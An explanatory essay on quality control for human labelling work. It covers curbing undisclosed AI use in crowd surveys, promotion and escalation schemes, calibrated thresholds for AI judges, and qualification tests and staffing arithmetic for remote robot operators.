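Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. In a larger Prolific experiment, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* found that a direct request, combined with showing the text as an image, reduced estimated AI use from 28% to 16%. Requests also stop some agents. In Xu and Malkin's tests in February 2026, Claude refused all 30 times when the survey included a request for human answers, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 attempts.

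It is usually better to allow copy and paste and record it than to block it, as long as workers know about the recording and agree to it. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27% of participants still seemed to be using AI, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Blocking also removes one of the best signs of AI use. But a client can learn little from the typing records of a checker who only clicks "correct" or "incorrect", so the client should ask her for a short written reason with some of her verdicts.

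Screen recording and locked browsers give stronger evidence but intrude more on privacy. They may capture private messages or block a screen reader that a blind worker needs, and they can't detect the use of a phone lying next to the keyboard. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, consider live sessions, in which people answer aloud on a video call, the strongest form of verification, but warn that they need far more staff. A supervised qualification test can't show who does the work afterwards.

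A reviewer can hold a short call with a worker, open a few of her recent tasks and ask why she chose those answers. This can expose someone who skipped the ordinary tasks, borrowed the account or copied a model's verdict. The call is affordable for professionals. If a worker and a reviewer each earn $100 an hour, a 15-minute call costs $50, less than 1% of what the worker earns in a month of 20-hour weeks. For a labeller who earns $60 a month at $12 an hour, a call of the same length with a reviewer paid $30 an hour costs $10.50, more than a sixth of her earnings. With low-paid labellers, the client might call only those whose records look suspicious, plus a few chosen at random.

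Honest people also forget why they made a decision, and some explain themselves badly in a second language. The reviewer should show the worker the whole task again and give her time to reread it. If her explanation is still poor, a supervised retest is fairer than closing her account.

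## Passing hard tasks to more skilled people

Even an honest, well-trained worker will meet items she can't judge reliably. Because experts are expensive and most items are easy, many clients give most items to ordinary workers and escalate the rest to more skilled ones. These clients have to decide who counts as more skilled, which items to escalate, and how to find mistakes in the items that aren't escalated.

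### How workers move up

*Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that turned restaurant menus and other price lists from small businesses' websites into structured data. Entry-level workers corrected the output of extraction software, which could take hours when the software had failed. Reviewers corrected their work, and the top reviewers also checked other reviewers. Of about 300 workers, 78% were entry-level, 12% were reviewers and 10% were top reviewers.

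A newcomer studied a guide for several days, took a quiz and then worked for four weeks while reviewers checked every task. After that, promotion depended on speed and quality. Quality was measured by the share of lines a reviewer changed in each recent task, taken at the 75th percentile, so that about three-quarters of the worker's tasks were no worse. This is better than an average, which can hide very poor work. Someone with 14 perfect tasks and six in which 30% of the lines are wrong has an average error of 9%, the same as someone who gets 9% wrong every time, but the first worker's 75th-percentile score is 30%.

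In *Crowd Guilds* (Whiting, Gamage and colleagues, 2016), workers decided each other's promotions. Software sent a random sample of each worker's tasks, without her name, to someone one level above her. The reviewer judged whether the work belonged one level lower, at her present level, or one or two levels higher. Whether she changed level depended on a moving average of ten reviews.

The researchers recruited 300 people from Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to a guild or a control group for two weeks. Members of the control group also rated each other, but the ratings had no consequences. Guild members were stricter, giving an average rating of 2.5 out of 4 compared with 3.0. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with accuracy on gold questions, compared with 0.18 in the control group, but the guild had only about 100 people, so this difference could be chance. A correlation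 of 0.36 means that the ratings explain about 13% of the variation in accuracy. This is better than approval rates, which had no significant relation to accuracy, but too weak to decide on its own who should check other people's work. One worker also complained that reviewers were being harsh to prove that they deserved their own level.

Gravity Spy, a project in which volunteers sort images of noise from gravitational-wave detectors, promotes them based on their answers to gold questions. Beginners start with two options and unlock more types of noise by agreeing with experts on images the experts have already labelled (Zevin, Jackson and colleagues, *Gravity Spy*, 2023). Beginners get images that a machine-learning model has classified confidently, while advanced volunteers get the doubtful ones. An image moves up a level if volunteers reach no consensus after a set number of attempts.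 In the original design, experts receive whatever the most advanced volunteers can't settle (*Gravity Spy*, 2016).

The team planned to use the model's most confident classifications as promotion questions, so that volunteers wouldn't waste effort on images whose labels were already known. It dropped the plan because the model was sometimes wrong even when its confidence was high, which would have counted against volunteers who answered correctly.

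In a randomised experiment, volunteers who progressed through the levels were more accurate and classified more images than those who got every type of noise at once. But the median volunteer leaves after two classifications, so the project needs many beginners to produce a few advanced members. Advanced volunteers and scientists independently identified the same new type of noise, and a model trained on the volunteers' examples did about as well as one trained on the scientists'.

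In Eyewire, a game in which players map neurons, Scouts flag faulty sections and Scythes repair them by removing wrongly joined pieces and extending unfinished branches. Both ranks require 50,000 points, 500 completed sections, about 90% accuracy and some participation in the community. To become a Mystic and take charge of whole cells, a Scythe must complete an average of 200 sections a month and make repairs with at least 95% accuracy. Rank can also control access to other work. Eyewire's *March Promotions* announced that a new project, Eyewire II, would open first to players ranked Scythe or above.

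The Mystic requirement is a good model because it measures accuracy at repairs, not just at ordinary play. A worker who types menus quickly and accurately may still be poor at noticing other people's mistakes. Before promoting her to reviewer, a client could give her ten finished tasks with known errors and count how many errors she finds and how many correct lines she wrongly changes.

### What sends an item up

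Disagreement between workers is the simplest trigger for escalation, and the one Centific used in production. It requires at least two people per item and can't reveal mistakes they share.

A worker can also ask for help or mark an answer as uncertain. According to Whiting and colleagues, managers on MobileWorks decided the final answer to tasks that workers had reported as difficult. This costs little, but it relies on workers to recognise what they don't know. A client can use gold questions to check whether they do. If a worker is right 96% of the time when she says she is sure and 70% when she says she isn't, her doubts are worth acting on. If both figures are near 85%, her doubts don't help the client find her wrong answers.

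Some items should go to an expert even when everyone is confident about the answer, because a mistake would be so harmful. For example, a client that labels personal information might escalate every text that seems to contain a passport number. This rule catches mistakes that all the workers agree on, as long as a person or software recognises which texts it applies to.

Software can estimate which work is likely to be wrong. Haas and colleagues trained a program to predict how many lines a reviewer would change, using details such as how long the task took, the time of day and the worker's past errors. Every few hours, the software reset the threshold for review so that the number of reviews matched the budget.

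Random audits are the remaining trigger, and the best way to find errors that nobody suspects. They also provide representative training data for a program that predicts errors. A program trained only on the tasks it selected for review would learn mostly from bad work and could misjudge the rest, so Haas and colleagues trained theirs only on randomly chosen reviews. In their example, 30% of tasks are reviewed, 25% because of their predicted errors and 5% at random. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used a similar combination for clinical trial documents, sending human experts the AI's low-confidence decisions and a random sample of the others.

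Haas and colleagues used the program to choose which tasks to review, and had the worst ones reviewed twice. With an average of one review per five tasks, this caught 118% more errors than reviewing tasks at random. With two reviews per five tasks, it caught 54% more. But they counted every line a reviewer changed as an error caught, so unnecessary changes improved the score.

To see whether reviews helped, two of the researchers compared versions of 71 tasks from before and after the first review, without knowing which was which. The reviewer had changed more than 5% of each task. The review improved 51 tasks, made no clear difference to 13 and made seven worse. About one in ten of these substantial corrections did harm, which is a good reason to check reviewers too.

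A second review mostly corrected different tasks from the first. Of the fifth of tasks that changed most in the first review, about 25% were also among the fifth that changed most in the second, only slightly more than the 20% expected by chance. The second reviewers may have been more skilled, or the first ones may have lost concentration on some tasks. In either case, few changes in the first review were poor evidence that a task was sound.

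### What an expert adds

Suppose a client asks three workers to judge each yes-or-no item, at $0.30 a judgement. Each worker is right 85% of the time. The client accepts unanimous answers and sends everything else to an expert, who is right 97% of the time and costs $6 an item.

If the workers' errors are independent, all three are right on 0.85³, or 61.4%, of items and all three are wrong on 0.15³, or 0.3%. They disagree on the remaining 38%. The average cost is $0.90 for the workers plus 0.38 × $6 for the expert, or about $3.20. The expert gets 3% of the escalated items wrong, which adds 1.1 percentage points to the 0.3% that all three workers get wrong, for a final error rate of 1.5% after rounding.

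This is half the error rate of an expert who does everything, at little more than half the price. Adding weaker workers improves on the expert because when three independent workers agree, they are wrong about once in 180 items, while the expert is wrong about once in 33.

Suppose that all three workers in the first tier give the same wrong answer on 5% of items, perhaps because the instructions omit an exception or because they all consult the same AI model. Since the workers agree, the expert never sees these items.

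| Arrangement | Cost per item | Error if mistakes are independent | Error if 5% of items mislead every worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers | $0.90 | 6.1% | 10.8% |
| Unanimous answer, otherwise expert | About $3.20 | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| Expert on everything | $6.00 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The tiered system now makes more than twice as many mistakes as the expert would alone. The client can't tell this from its accounts, which show only that the cost has fallen to about $3.10. If the workers do better on ordinary items, so that each is still right 85% of the time overall, the error rate is 5.9% but the cost is even lower, at about $2.50. A client that tracks only spending and agreement would think its workers were getting better.

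Adding more workers doesn't help, since they would make the same mistake. The Dawid-Skene method doesn't help either, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. The client has to have an expert check some of the items that everyone agreed on. It should expect about eight errors in 100 randomly chosen accepted items, compared with fewer than one if workers' errors were independent.

An expert who is wrong 3% of the time will dispute roughly three of every 100 correct answers, so even a system with independent errors would seem to have three or four wrong answers per 100. A second expert should therefore check the disputed answers. The audit costs $600 plus the second opinions, or a little over six cents per item for a job of 10,000 items.

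If the audit finds eight real errors, the client should check whether any of them share a cause before paying for more expert time. If five come from the same misunderstood rule, for example, the client can correct the instructions, write gold questions about that rule and recheck the accepted items it affects.

### A guarantee of agreement with people

When an AI model does the first-tier work, there may be no second worker to disagree with it. The client can check how confident the model is, but must still decide how much confidence is enough to accept its answer. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a way to choose this threshold for AI judges, which are models that pick the better of two answers.

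The method begins with about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. The model judges the same comparisons and gives each verdict a confidence score. The software sets a very high confidence threshold and counts how many verdicts above it differ from the majority of the human judges. It then lowers the threshold step by step, accepting more verdicts each time, and stops when there is no longer enough evidence that disagreement is below the client's limit.

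A threshold passes only if the disagreement rate stays within the client's limit after allowing for chance variation in the sample. Suppose the client will tolerate 10% disagreement and wants 90% certainty. If 12 of 200 accepted verdicts differ from the human majority, the observed rate is 6% and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%, so the threshold passes. If 16 differ, the observed rate is 8%, but the true rate could be 11%, so the threshold fails.

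The confidence score also needs care, because models tend to be overconfident. When Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4 how confident it was on one set of comparisons, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points. They reduced this gap to about ten points by simulating a panel. For each of up to five people, they gave the model examples of that person's past judgements and asked for a verdict, then averaged the results.

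If the first model isn't confident enough, a stronger one tries, with its own confidence threshold. The researchers used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. In one experiment with summaries, the target was 90% agreement. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met that target 91% of the time, in line with its guarantee. Choosing the threshold from GPT-4's observed agreement, without allowing for chance variation, met the target only 48% of the time.

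In tests on chatbot answers, the full panel of five cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item. A panel of one cost about a third less than GPT-4 and accepted 61% of items, compared with 63% for the full panel. Most of the saving came from the thresholds and the cheaper models, so the simulated panel seems hard to justify unless coverage matters a great deal.

The guarantee covers only agreement with the human majority, not correctness. In the three-worker example, a model that repeated the workers' shared mistakes would pass easily if the same workers had supplied the calibration answers. If experts supplied them instead, the method could expose those mistakes. The client could also use expert answers to test the workers, treating unanimity as a confidence score, and would find that about 8% of unanimous answers were wrong.

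The agreement rate is an average over all accepted items. A judge that agrees with people on 93% of ordinary items, but on only 33% of a rare kind that makes up one item in 20, still reaches 90% overall. If the rare kind is dangerous, the client needs a separate threshold for it and enough examples of it to set that threshold.

The calibration items must also resemble the later ones. The guarantee held when Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and then judged answers from others, but a new topic or language could be a bigger change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports that such guarantees fail when the data change unless someone verifies them again. It proposes a separate threshold for each known type of data and a cautious one for anything unfamiliar.

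Finally, the method leaves some items unjudged, including 44% of those in the experiment with summaries. Jung and colleagues escalate only to other models, so a client that needs every item judged must still find people for the rest. Those people will probably find the items difficult too, since an average of 82% of human judges agreed with the majority on items the models declined, compared with 90% on the others. Some of the declined items may have no right answer for an expert to find.

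### Routing between AI, crowd and expert

Newer systems add people to the sequence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an AI judge searches the web when its confidence in its verdict on an answer is low, and passes the item to a person only if its confidence stays low. This order makes sense when the judge lacks a fact that anyone could look up.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets two thresholds on a model's uncertainty. A fast model answers the easiest items, a slower reasoning model takes the middle group, and people label the rest. The software chooses the cheapest pair of thresholds that keeps the error rate below a limit with high probability. With a 5% error limit on a set of mathematics problems, the average error was 4.0% and the cost was 78.5% lower than having people label everything.

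That saving is a poor guide to a real budget, because Zeng and colleagues set the price of a human label at 32,768 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). That is the length of the longest answer the models could produce, and people's wages don't depend on it. The researchers also treated human labels as always correct. If a fifth of the items go to people who are wrong 3% of the time, their mistakes add 0.6 percentage points to the error rate.

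The middle tier sometimes adds little. On a broad knowledge test, adding the reasoning model to the fast model and people raised the saving only from 49.0% to 49.4%. On programming problems, using both models saved 86%, compared with 75% for the reasoning model and people without the fast model.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a working e-commerce labelling operation. The router estimates where a direct answer is enough, where reasoning is likely to help and where neither can be trusted. People label the last group, and their answers become examples for improving the prompts, the rules and the router. The paper recommends recalibrating the system for every new pair of models. New models appear often, so a client can expect to pay for new expert labels several times a year.

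Sending an item to a stronger model helps only if that model is better at the task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) accepts a cheap judge's confident decisions and escalates the others to a stronger AI judge. But when judging prose without a reference answer, every AI judge tested did little better than guessing and was still confident. For such work, the client needs a person, or a rule that stops confident verdicts from going through automatically.

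One model's repeated answers to a question can agree and still be wrong, as can answers from workers who share a mistake. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer medical exam questions 20 times each. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Agreement was a much better sign of a correct answer on mathematics problems. A client therefore has to measure how often agreed answers are right for each kind of task.

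Accepted answers make it harder to learn when to escalate, because nobody finds out whether they were right. If the model happens to get the first few escalated items of some type right, the system may rate it as reliable, stop escalating that type and never correct the error. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by starting with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy and raising it only as expert answers accumulate. Random audits serve the same purpose and are easier to explain to the people paying for them.

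Audits will need to be larger as models improve. If 0.5% of accepted answers are wrong, an audit of 100 answers has about a 40% chance of finding at least one error.

Experts can improve label definitions as well as settle individual items. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used disagreement between AI models to identify which of 30 label definitions needed work, and in some versions experts revised or clarified only 12. If many escalations come from one vague definition, rewriting it may save more expert time than any change to the escalation threshold.

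### When the experts are overloaded

The three-worker example assumes that an expert is always available. With 1,000 items a day and ten minutes per escalated item, the 383 escalations take about 64 hours, or a full day's work for eight experts. If the workers' accuracy falls from 85% to 80%, they disagree on 48% of items instead of 38%. The experts can handle only 384 a day, so the backlog grows by 96 items a day and reaches 480 by the end of a five-day week.

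In Gravity Spy, a member of the science team had to examine each proposal for a new type of noise, and some volunteers waited many months for a decision. The team trained students to help, but the students soon became busy or left. Only one person could answer certain questions. According to Zevin and colleagues, some volunteer moderators knew as much as the students and even some of the scientists, but lacked formal training and access to restricted resources. Giving these moderators more authority would probably have helped more than recruiting another group of students.

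A client can also escalate fewer items when the queue for experts is long. Suppose a wrong answer costs $40 and an expert review costs $6. If the expert is always right, escalation is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 15%. If adding an item to the queue also causes $6 of delay to other work, that threshold rises to 30%. Saketos and colleagues work out how to adjust the threshold as the queue length changes. In their simulations, ignoring the queue was much more expensive when experts were slow. But the method assumes that experts are never wrong and that harder items take no longer to review, so it probably underestimates the harm a backlog causes. Where a mistake could injure someone, the client should hire more experts instead of raising the threshold.

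A simple queue also doesn't account for tired experts making more mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as changing with the amount of work already done, and sets upper and lower limits on workload. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) estimates what each person or model is good at while keeping each one's workload within its capacity. Without capacity limits, the best expert tends to get every task.

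### Paying people to admit doubt

A worker who earns $0.30 for an answer and nothing for escalating has a strong incentive to guess. If the client instead penalises her for each mistake she failed to escalate, she will escalate anything that looks slightly unusual, and the experts will get more tasks than they can handle.

Promotion rules can create the same problem by accident. In Argonaut, workers could leave comments in the text to explain a difficulty, such as a website with no menu. Reviewers sometimes reworded these comments, and the software counted the changes as the worker's errors, which had a large effect on scores for nearly empty tasks. A worker who explained a problem could therefore look worse than one who submitted an empty page without comment, until Haas and colleagues noticed and removed comments from the calculation.

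A better payment rule pays slightly less for escalating than for a right answer, but more than for a wrong one. If a right answer pays $0.30, a wrong one nothing and escalating $0.21, a worker can expect to earn more by escalating when she thinks her chance of being right is below 70%. Workers could abuse this rule by escalating everything unread and collecting $0.21 each time, so the client should include easy gold questions and pay nothing for escalating those. The client also needs to know which answers were wrong, so the rule works only for gold questions and items that an expert has checked.

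### When the expert follows the crowd

An expert who sees the earlier answers may be tempted to accept the majority answer without checking it, since it is right 85% of the time when the three workers in the example disagree. But if the expert does this on a third of the escalated items, the final error rate doubles from 1.5% to 3.0%, and the client still pays $6 for each escalated item.

For short questions, the remedy is to hide the workers' answers until the expert has given her own. She can then see them and revise her answer, and the client can track how often she does. This is impractical for a long menu or a text with many labels, where starting again would waste most of the earlier work. Centific's reviewers, for instance, chose the better of two versions and corrected it. For tasks like these, the client can occasionally plant a known error in the version the expert receives. If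 she often misses errors she would have avoided when working from scratch, she is trusting the workers' version too much, and a second independent opinion on the riskiest items would be worth paying for.

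## Testing people who operate and supervise robots

A test for people who operate or supervise robots has to run in real time, usually in a simulator or with a robot in a closed area, because timing affects whether an instruction is right. An otherwise correct instruction can come too late to help, or so early that it interrupts a robot that was about to free itself. A gold question about a photo doesn't test this, because its right answer is the same whenever the worker gives it.

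A test also has to measure several abilities. If a delivery robot is stuck behind a van and doesn't ask for help, the operator has to notice. She then has to judge whether to step in or give it a few more seconds. If she steers, she has to allow for the delay on the video link, and if she wedges a wheel against the kerb, she has to free it. Sometimes she should stop the robot and send someone to fetch it. A person who steers well may be slow to notice trouble, so one overall score can hide a dangerous weakness.

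### Failed attempts that cost nothing

Some people steer robots only to produce training data. They guide a robot arm through a task, and developers train a model to imitate them. In *ROBOTURK* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), remote contractors did this with a simulated arm, using an iPhone as the controller and watching the arm in a web browser. They made 3,224 attempts, and the researchers kept the 2,218 that succeeded. The failed attempts, nearly a third of the total, wasted only some time and computing.

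A client hardly needs a qualification test when failures do little harm. In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a two-armed robot near a university café and let anyone with a university card use it after a tutorial of less than a minute. More than 200 people used it. The team made the robot hard to misuse instead of screening users, with plexiglass around the arms and software that kept the arms from hitting each other. They scored the quality of each attempt afterwards. Training the robot on this data first, and then on expert demonstrations, improved its performance by up to 20%.

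*COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,746 demonstrations in five days from more than 50 inexperienced people in nine countries, who all used smartphones to steer simulated arms. It trained its models on the half of the demonstrations in which the gripper travelled the least. Two of the four models lifted a cube every time, but none completed a longer kitchen task in more than 12% of trials.

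The distance a robot arm travels while moving a cube is a reasonable measure of the operator's skill, because a long path usually means the person is struggling. Distance would be a bad measure for a delivery robot, because an operator who steers it well clear of a toddler takes a longer path than one who squeezes past.

With live robots, the client also can't discard the failures. If an operator on a busy street failed as often as the *ROBOTURK* contractors, about three in ten of her interventions would leave the robot stuck or make things worse. The client has to find out how often she fails before she starts. One cheap source of evidence is her earlier work on demonstrations. A client that collects demonstrations could delete the failed attempts from the training data but keep them in the worker's record, because they show what she does when something goes wrong.

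### Learning to steer

Novices can learn the controls quickly. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues, 2019), 54 people used a phone app to steer three real robot arms over the internet. Their tasks were to find objects in a cluttered bin, stack cups and bowls, or flatten laundry. Everyone began with a supervised hour, including a five-minute tutorial, and could then continue unsupervised. The app checked that people held the phone correctly and moved it slowly, and they could directly contact the staff monitoring the robots.

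People finished the search and laundry tasks faster as they gained experience. They rotated the phone more but put about as much effort into moving it as before, which suggests they had learned better movements and weren't just hurrying. However, people chose how much to do after the first hour, so those with a lot of practice may have been better from the start.

*COBALT* tested training more directly. Its course begins with simple exercises in moving the gripper to a target and lining up a beam. Learners then repeat these exercises against the clock and trace increasingly thin lines. Six of 12 participants, chosen at random, took the course before attempting four manipulation tasks. They restarted tasks less often and finished them faster than the other six, whichever controller they used.

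With six people in each group, one or two naturally skilled participants could account for much of this. The reported p-value for completion time, below 0.0001, doesn't rule that out, because the test statistic could give such a low value only if the analysis counted attempts instead of people. The training is still worth copying, since it's cheap and the timed exercises could also serve as a qualification test. Agarwal and colleagues don't propose a pass mark, and a client would have to check that scores on the exercises predict performance on the real task.

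The effect of delay is harder to measure with a short exercise. In the *ROBOTURK* study, eight students sorted objects into bins over a simulated connection. Raising the delay in each direction from 20 to 120 milliseconds made no significant difference to how long they took. But when people in California did the same task through servers in China, they took 28 seconds longer on average than through servers in Oregon. That is a large increase for a task that had taken about 90 seconds with a phone in an earlier test, so it's safer to test operators on the connection they will use.

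A steering test needs obstacles that move, unlike the objects in a bin, and it should record near misses as well as collisions. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 120 milliseconds each way, a delivery robot travels 36 centimetres between filming a hazard and receiving the operator's response, even if she reacts instantly. With a normal reaction time, it travels much further.

### What the first two minutes reveal

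A client can also start people on the job and quickly replace those who do it badly. Machlev and Sarne (2020), in *Predicting Crowdworkers' Performance as Human-Sensors for Robot Navigation*, tried this with 74 Mechanical Turk workers and a simulated boat that chased birds away from a fish pond. The workers clicked on birds as they landed, and the software planned the boat's route. In each 15-minute session, 750 birds appeared, and the boat chased away an average of 465. Without human help, sailing a fixed pattern round the pond, it would have chased away 286. With a few of the workers, it chased away fewer than that.

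Workers' scores in the first two minutes had a correlation of 0.74 with their scores for the whole session. Because the first two minutes count towards the total, the correlation would be about 0.37 even if performance varied at random from minute to minute. The observed correlation is twice that, so the early score does seem to measure something lasting.

The boat's software couldn't calculate this score during real work, because it had data only on the birds that workers had marked. Machlev and Sarne therefore tried to predict performance from behaviour, such as the number of clicks, cancelled marks and seconds in which the boat had nowhere to go. The first predictions were poor, because the workers were doing two different jobs. Some marked as many birds as they could, as the researchers had asked. Others marked one to three birds, waited for the boat to reach them and marked a few more,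 effectively steering it. Machlev and Sarne called the first group "sensors" and the second "operators".

Using the first two minutes of a session, the program classified workers as "operators" or "sensors" with 82% accuracy, or 86% when it was also trained on data from the rest of the sessions. Only 30 of the 74 workers were "operators", so always guessing "sensor" would have been right 59% of the time. Separate predictions for each group explained 58% of the variation in scores among "sensors" and 19% among "operators".

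The researchers then calculated how replacing workers with low predicted scores after two minutes would have changed the results. The average would have risen from 465 birds to 496, or about 7%. The 67% improvement reported in the paper's introduction is the share of the possible gain, since perfect predictions would have raised the average to 511. Even 7% is probably optimistic, because it comes from the replacement rule that worked best on these same 74 people. The definition of an "operator" also required a score above 400, so identifying one already meant predicting that she wouldn't score badly.

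The two styles matter more than the 7%. All the workers had passed a short quiz and a practice round, yet many still didn't do the job as described. This didn't hurt their results in this experiment, partly because the route-planning software was fairly simple. With better software, the boat would benefit from information about every bird, and a worker who insisted on steering would hold it back. The same could happen in remote assistance, so a qualification test should check whether the candidate leaves the planning to the robot, and pay should not depend only on the result.

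A client with a simulator can also score the first few minutes directly, without most of the guesswork, because it knows where every simulated bird or pedestrian is. Scores from the first five minutes predicted whole-session scores better than scores from the first two. The correlation was 0.93, but this is again inflated because those five minutes are part of the session.

### Judging a recorded session

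On real jobs, someone may have to watch a recording to judge how well an operator did. Nimni and Sarne (2020), in *Effective Operator Summaries Extraction*, tested ways to do this with less work. They chose eight 20-minute sessions, which differed widely in quality, from a version of the bird task in which workers steered the boat themselves. Six hundred Mechanical Turk workers then each watched one session in one of several ways and rated it from 1 to 10.

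Software made a short version of each session by dividing it into 40 half-minute periods and taking a six-second clip from each. It chose clips in which the operator seemed especially attentive or inattentive, based on things like how long the boat had been idle and how recently the operator had changed its route.

| What the rater watched | Minutes | Correlation between one rating and birds chased away |
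|---|---|---|
| Full session | 20 | 0.09 |
| Full session, with a rating every two minutes | 20 | 0.28 |
| Full session at double speed | 10 | 0.15 |
| Full session at five times normal speed | 4 | −0.02 |
| Random clips | 4 | 0.13 |
| Selected clips | 4 | 0.35 |

A single rating of the full session was almost worthless, even though the rater could have counted the birds. Nimni and Sarne suspect that people got bored or couldn't weigh up 20 minutes of events at the end. Ratings of the selected clips were better, but a single one was still too unreliable to decide whether someone should keep their job.

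Averaging about 20 ratings per session raised the correlation for the selected clips substantially, to 0.75. This takes 80 minutes of raters' time, which costs $16 per session at $12 an hour. That is affordable for a probation period but not for every shift. A program trained on 60 other sessions also reached 0.75, and averaging its predictions with the ratings gave 0.83.

With only eight sessions, a measured correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95. Choosing sessions that differed so much probably also made the raters' job easier. The ranking of the methods is uncertain too, though it makes sense that people judge short clips more carefully.

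A summary like this shows only a fifth of the session and could easily leave out a two-second near miss, which is a more serious flaw for robots among pedestrians. The client should add every emergency stop, collision warning and takeover to the clips, and have an experienced operator review those events. Crowdworkers can judge whether someone seems attentive, but they may not know which gap was too narrow.

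### When to leave the robot alone

Stepping in at the right time takes knowledge of the particular robot. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues studied this at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency (*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 2026). Twenty-seven people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. It eventually got stuck in three of them, and in the fourth it turned into a tunnel it had already explored instead of a new one. Participants could intervene once in each scenario by marking a place for the robot to go. Until they intervened, the robot's movements were a recording, so everyone saw the same events.

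The researchers sorted participants into 11 novices, 11 people with some experience of robotics or AI and five experienced users. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, whereas experienced users waited longer. One experienced user thought afterwards that the robot would have corrected itself if given more time.

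The team ran the simulation forward from each intervention and compared the area explored with what the robot would have covered alone. Experienced users and the middle group did better than the unaided robot. Novices did not do significantly better, and some of their interventions made things worse. Novices often sent the robot the wrong way or into a narrow tunnel.

In the wrong-tunnel scenario, only a few participants noticed the robot's one mistake. They also interrupted the robot when it was working well, and on the whole it did better alone than with human help.

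Participants' confidence did not match their ability. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced users 6.8 and the middle group 4.2, even though the middle group did better than the novices. Asking these participants whether they felt ready would not have helped a client identify the most capable, although the sample is small.

The study has other limits. It had only five experienced users, and the researchers grouped people by what they said about their own background. The main analysis also treated the 108 interventions as if they came from 108 different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Nobody could correct a bad first intervention, so the study can't measure recovery. The tunnel had nobody else in it, so acting too early only wasted time, but on a pavement the client may want a new operator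 to stop the robot a little early.

Still, the method would make a good qualification test. The client can record situations from its own robots, let each candidate intervene, and then simulate the outcome. To pass, a candidate should at least have to do better than the robot alone. Some of the recordings should show a robot that frees itself after 15 seconds, so that candidates who always step in lose marks. Others should show a robot that drives smoothly into trouble.

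Familiarity with the robot can probably be taught faster than robotics in general. The five experienced users had either worked with this simulator for one to five years or had a strong background in robotics or AI, so it's unclear which kind of knowledge helped. The client could inexpensively test whether familiarity is enough by showing trainees 50 recordings of the robot getting stuck, asking each time whether it will recover, and then playing the rest of the recording. If trainees get better at judging when to step in, the client doesn't need to search for experts.

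Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to notice the problem. The researchers describe this preference as stronger among novices, but the difference between groups was not significant. Requests would make the job easier for everyone, provided the robot detects that it needs help. The robot in the wrong tunnel did not, and apparently neither did a Serve Robotics robot in Los Angeles that repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, according to Serve, nobody was controlling the robot remotely and a system meant to give way to pedestrians had instead blocked the man's path. An operator who only answers requests would not have seen this happen.

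### One operator, 20 robots

Delivery companies are moving towards having robots request help, because nobody can watch 20 video feeds properly. Woowa Brothers runs more than 20 robots in Seoul for its delivery service Baemin. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that the company's operators used to watch every robot continuously, and that the system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. One operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level.

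An operator with eight times as many robots and an eighth as many interventions per delivery handles about as many problems as before, assuming each robot makes the same number of deliveries. But the easy problems have presumably gone, and she now joins each problem without having seen what led up to it. A test for this job should place the candidate in a scene already under way and measure how long she takes to understand it.

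The 99.2% in Lee's headline is a share of distance, not of journeys or time. The robots cover more than 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves, so the remaining 0.8% is about 56 kilometres, or 14 hours of travel for the whole fleet at a walking pace of 4 kilometres an hour. Those hours exclude the time robots stand still while they wait for an operator or while the operator looks around. To decide how many operators it needs, a company has to know how often robots request help and how long each request takes.

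Suppose one operator looks after 20 robots and each needs help 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none needs help at a given moment is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The chance that exactly one does is 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹, or 27%. Two or more therefore need help at once about 6% of the time.

When a robot stops, the chance that at least one of the other 19 also needs help is 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or 32%. If each request takes a minute, the operator gets about 24 an hour, and nearly eight of them arrive while another robot needs help.

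| Robots per operator | Share of time each needs help | Two or more need help at once | Chance that a stopped robot has competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 6% | 32% |
| 20 | 3% | 12% | 44% |
| 20 | 5% | 26% | 62% |
| 30 | 2% | 12% | 44% |

Better robots don't necessarily shorten the wait. Rojas reports that Serve cut supervisor interventions by a third in the early rollout of new navigation software. In the table, a cut of that size, from 3% to 2%, halves the share of time when requests overlap. But if the company then gives each operator 30 robots instead of 20, that share returns to 12%.

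Sharing robots between operators reduces waiting. If two operators supervise 20 robots each, at least one robot will be waiting about 12% of the time, because one operator can be overloaded while the other is idle. If they share all 40, a robot has to wait only when three or more need help at once, which happens less than 5% of the time. Each operator then needs to know twice as many streets, so the qualification test has to cover both areas.

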